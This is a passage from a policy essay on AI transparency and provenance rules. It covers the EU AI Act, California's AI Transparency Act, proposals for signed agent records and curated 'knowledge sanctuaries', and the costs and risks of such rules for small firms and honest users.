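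Article 50 also does not require generated content to be accurate. A chatbot can identify itself as AI, mark every answer and still give the wrong tax deadline. Other parts of the AI Act address poor accuracy, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. A general chatbot that answers tax questions would probably not count as high-risk.

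California's AI Transparency Act, amended in 2025, takes a similar approach to the EU. From 2 August 2026, it requires developers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in generated pictures, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, large online platforms must also show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly remove it where technically feasible. That would address one of the main weaknesses of signed records. However, the Act does not require hidden marks in text, and none of these duties involves checking whether an answer is right.

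### Responsibility and shared sources

Disclosure laws leave open what else companies owe to people who rely on their systems. In her Blog of the APA essay, Judith Simon starts from the principle that people with more power are more responsible for the consequences of what they do and fail to do. A developer can change how millions of people encounter a chatbot, while a user can only decide how to treat its answers. Tarsney thinks AI-generated content should have to meet stricter standards against deception than we usually set for people.

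Simon's principle supports duties in three areas. In design, developers should make clear when a user is talking to a machine, and should separate text the system has found from text it has generated. In public discourse, companies should not advertise chatbots as empathetic or as the future of search, and journalists and researchers should not repeat these claims, which Simon regards as deeply misleading. In governance, lawmakers should hold companies responsible for negligence as well as deliberate deception. A company that advertised its chatbot as a search engine could then share the blame when users mistook an email the chatbot had invented for one it had found.

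Marchal and colleagues think that a watermark showing that AI made something gives too little information when several AI agents may have worked on it. Their proposed provenance system would record who created the content, why, and on whose authority. Each agent would have a secure credential with details such as its developer, version and main training data. When one agent requested information from another, both would log the request, the sources and how they weighed them. Users could then check whether an auditor had tested the version that answered them, and investigators could trace an error back to the agent that introduced it.

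They also want developers to log significant updates publicly, because updates make old test results less useful, and to retract outputs that prove false. They would have the public, including experts and community representatives, help decide how many errors to allow in fields such as medicine and law. A standard set this way would be a better basis for trust than a developer's own assurance, because people who could be harmed by errors would have a say in it.

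Checkers also need sources that do not depend on the systems they are checking. Marchal and colleagues therefore propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have selected and verified. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain them. If a chatbot invents a historical treaty and dozens of websites copy it, a historian could look for the treaty in such a collection instead of counting the websites that mention it. A match there would be much stronger evidence than agreement from a second chatbot trained on the same websites.

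Sanctuaries would work best for knowledge that changes slowly and be less useful for breaking news or this year's tax rules. Their curators would have to correct old mistakes without introducing new ones, and decide what to include when experts or cultures disagree. Marchal and colleagues recognise that standards of evidence vary and want communities to have a say in how AI systems represent their knowledge. They also call for investment in librarians, editors, journalists and others who produce and check knowledge, without whom a sanctuary would soon be out of date.

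### Cost, capture and honest users

Provenance rules can favour large companies. If a marking system costs €200,000, a company with ten million users pays two cents per user, while one with 10,000 users pays €20. *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) notes that open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50. Shared free tools would reduce these costs, and the EU sets lower maximum fines for smaller companies. But exempting small developers altogether would give anyone who wanted unmarked content an easy way to get it.

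Large companies could also gain control over what people regard as trustworthy. Someone has to decide whose certificates viewing software recognises, and a small newspaper without a recognised certificate might look suspicious. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that centralised technical and legal control relies on circular reasoning, because designers who want AI to resist misinformation must already know what counts as misinformation. It argues instead for a system in which many human intermediaries challenge one another.

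This is a strong argument against letting one company or agency decide what is true, but it is less convincing against provenance, because a signature only identifies the signer. Rival checkers can use the same signature and still disagree about the content. Courts already combine shared records with competition, since both sides can search the same legal database and each has a reason to expose cases the other has invented. A provenance system would be safer from capture if several independent bodies could issue certificates and users could choose which bodies to recognise.

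Honest people may bear much of the remaining burden. Those who disclose their AI use can lose others' trust, as earlier experiments found, while those who remove the marks avoid this. Provenance records can also endanger people who need anonymity. Marchal and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use the data for surveillance. A good system should let a witness to police violence, for example, prove that her video is unaltered without revealing her name. PLMJ reports that the European code recommends adding further data to signed records only if it contains no personal or commercial information.

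Even people who never use AI could suffer if signed records became common. Suppose people post 1,000 genuine videos of protests and 100 fakes, and none of the fakes has a valid signature. If cameras sign 300 of the genuine videos, 700 of the 800 unsigned videos are genuine, or 87.5%. If cameras sign 900, only 100 of the 200 unsigned videos are genuine. A witness whose old phone can't sign videos is as honest as before, but viewers now have good reason to be only 50% confident that her video is genuine. She would need other evidence, such as the second recording that helped confirm the footage of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis.
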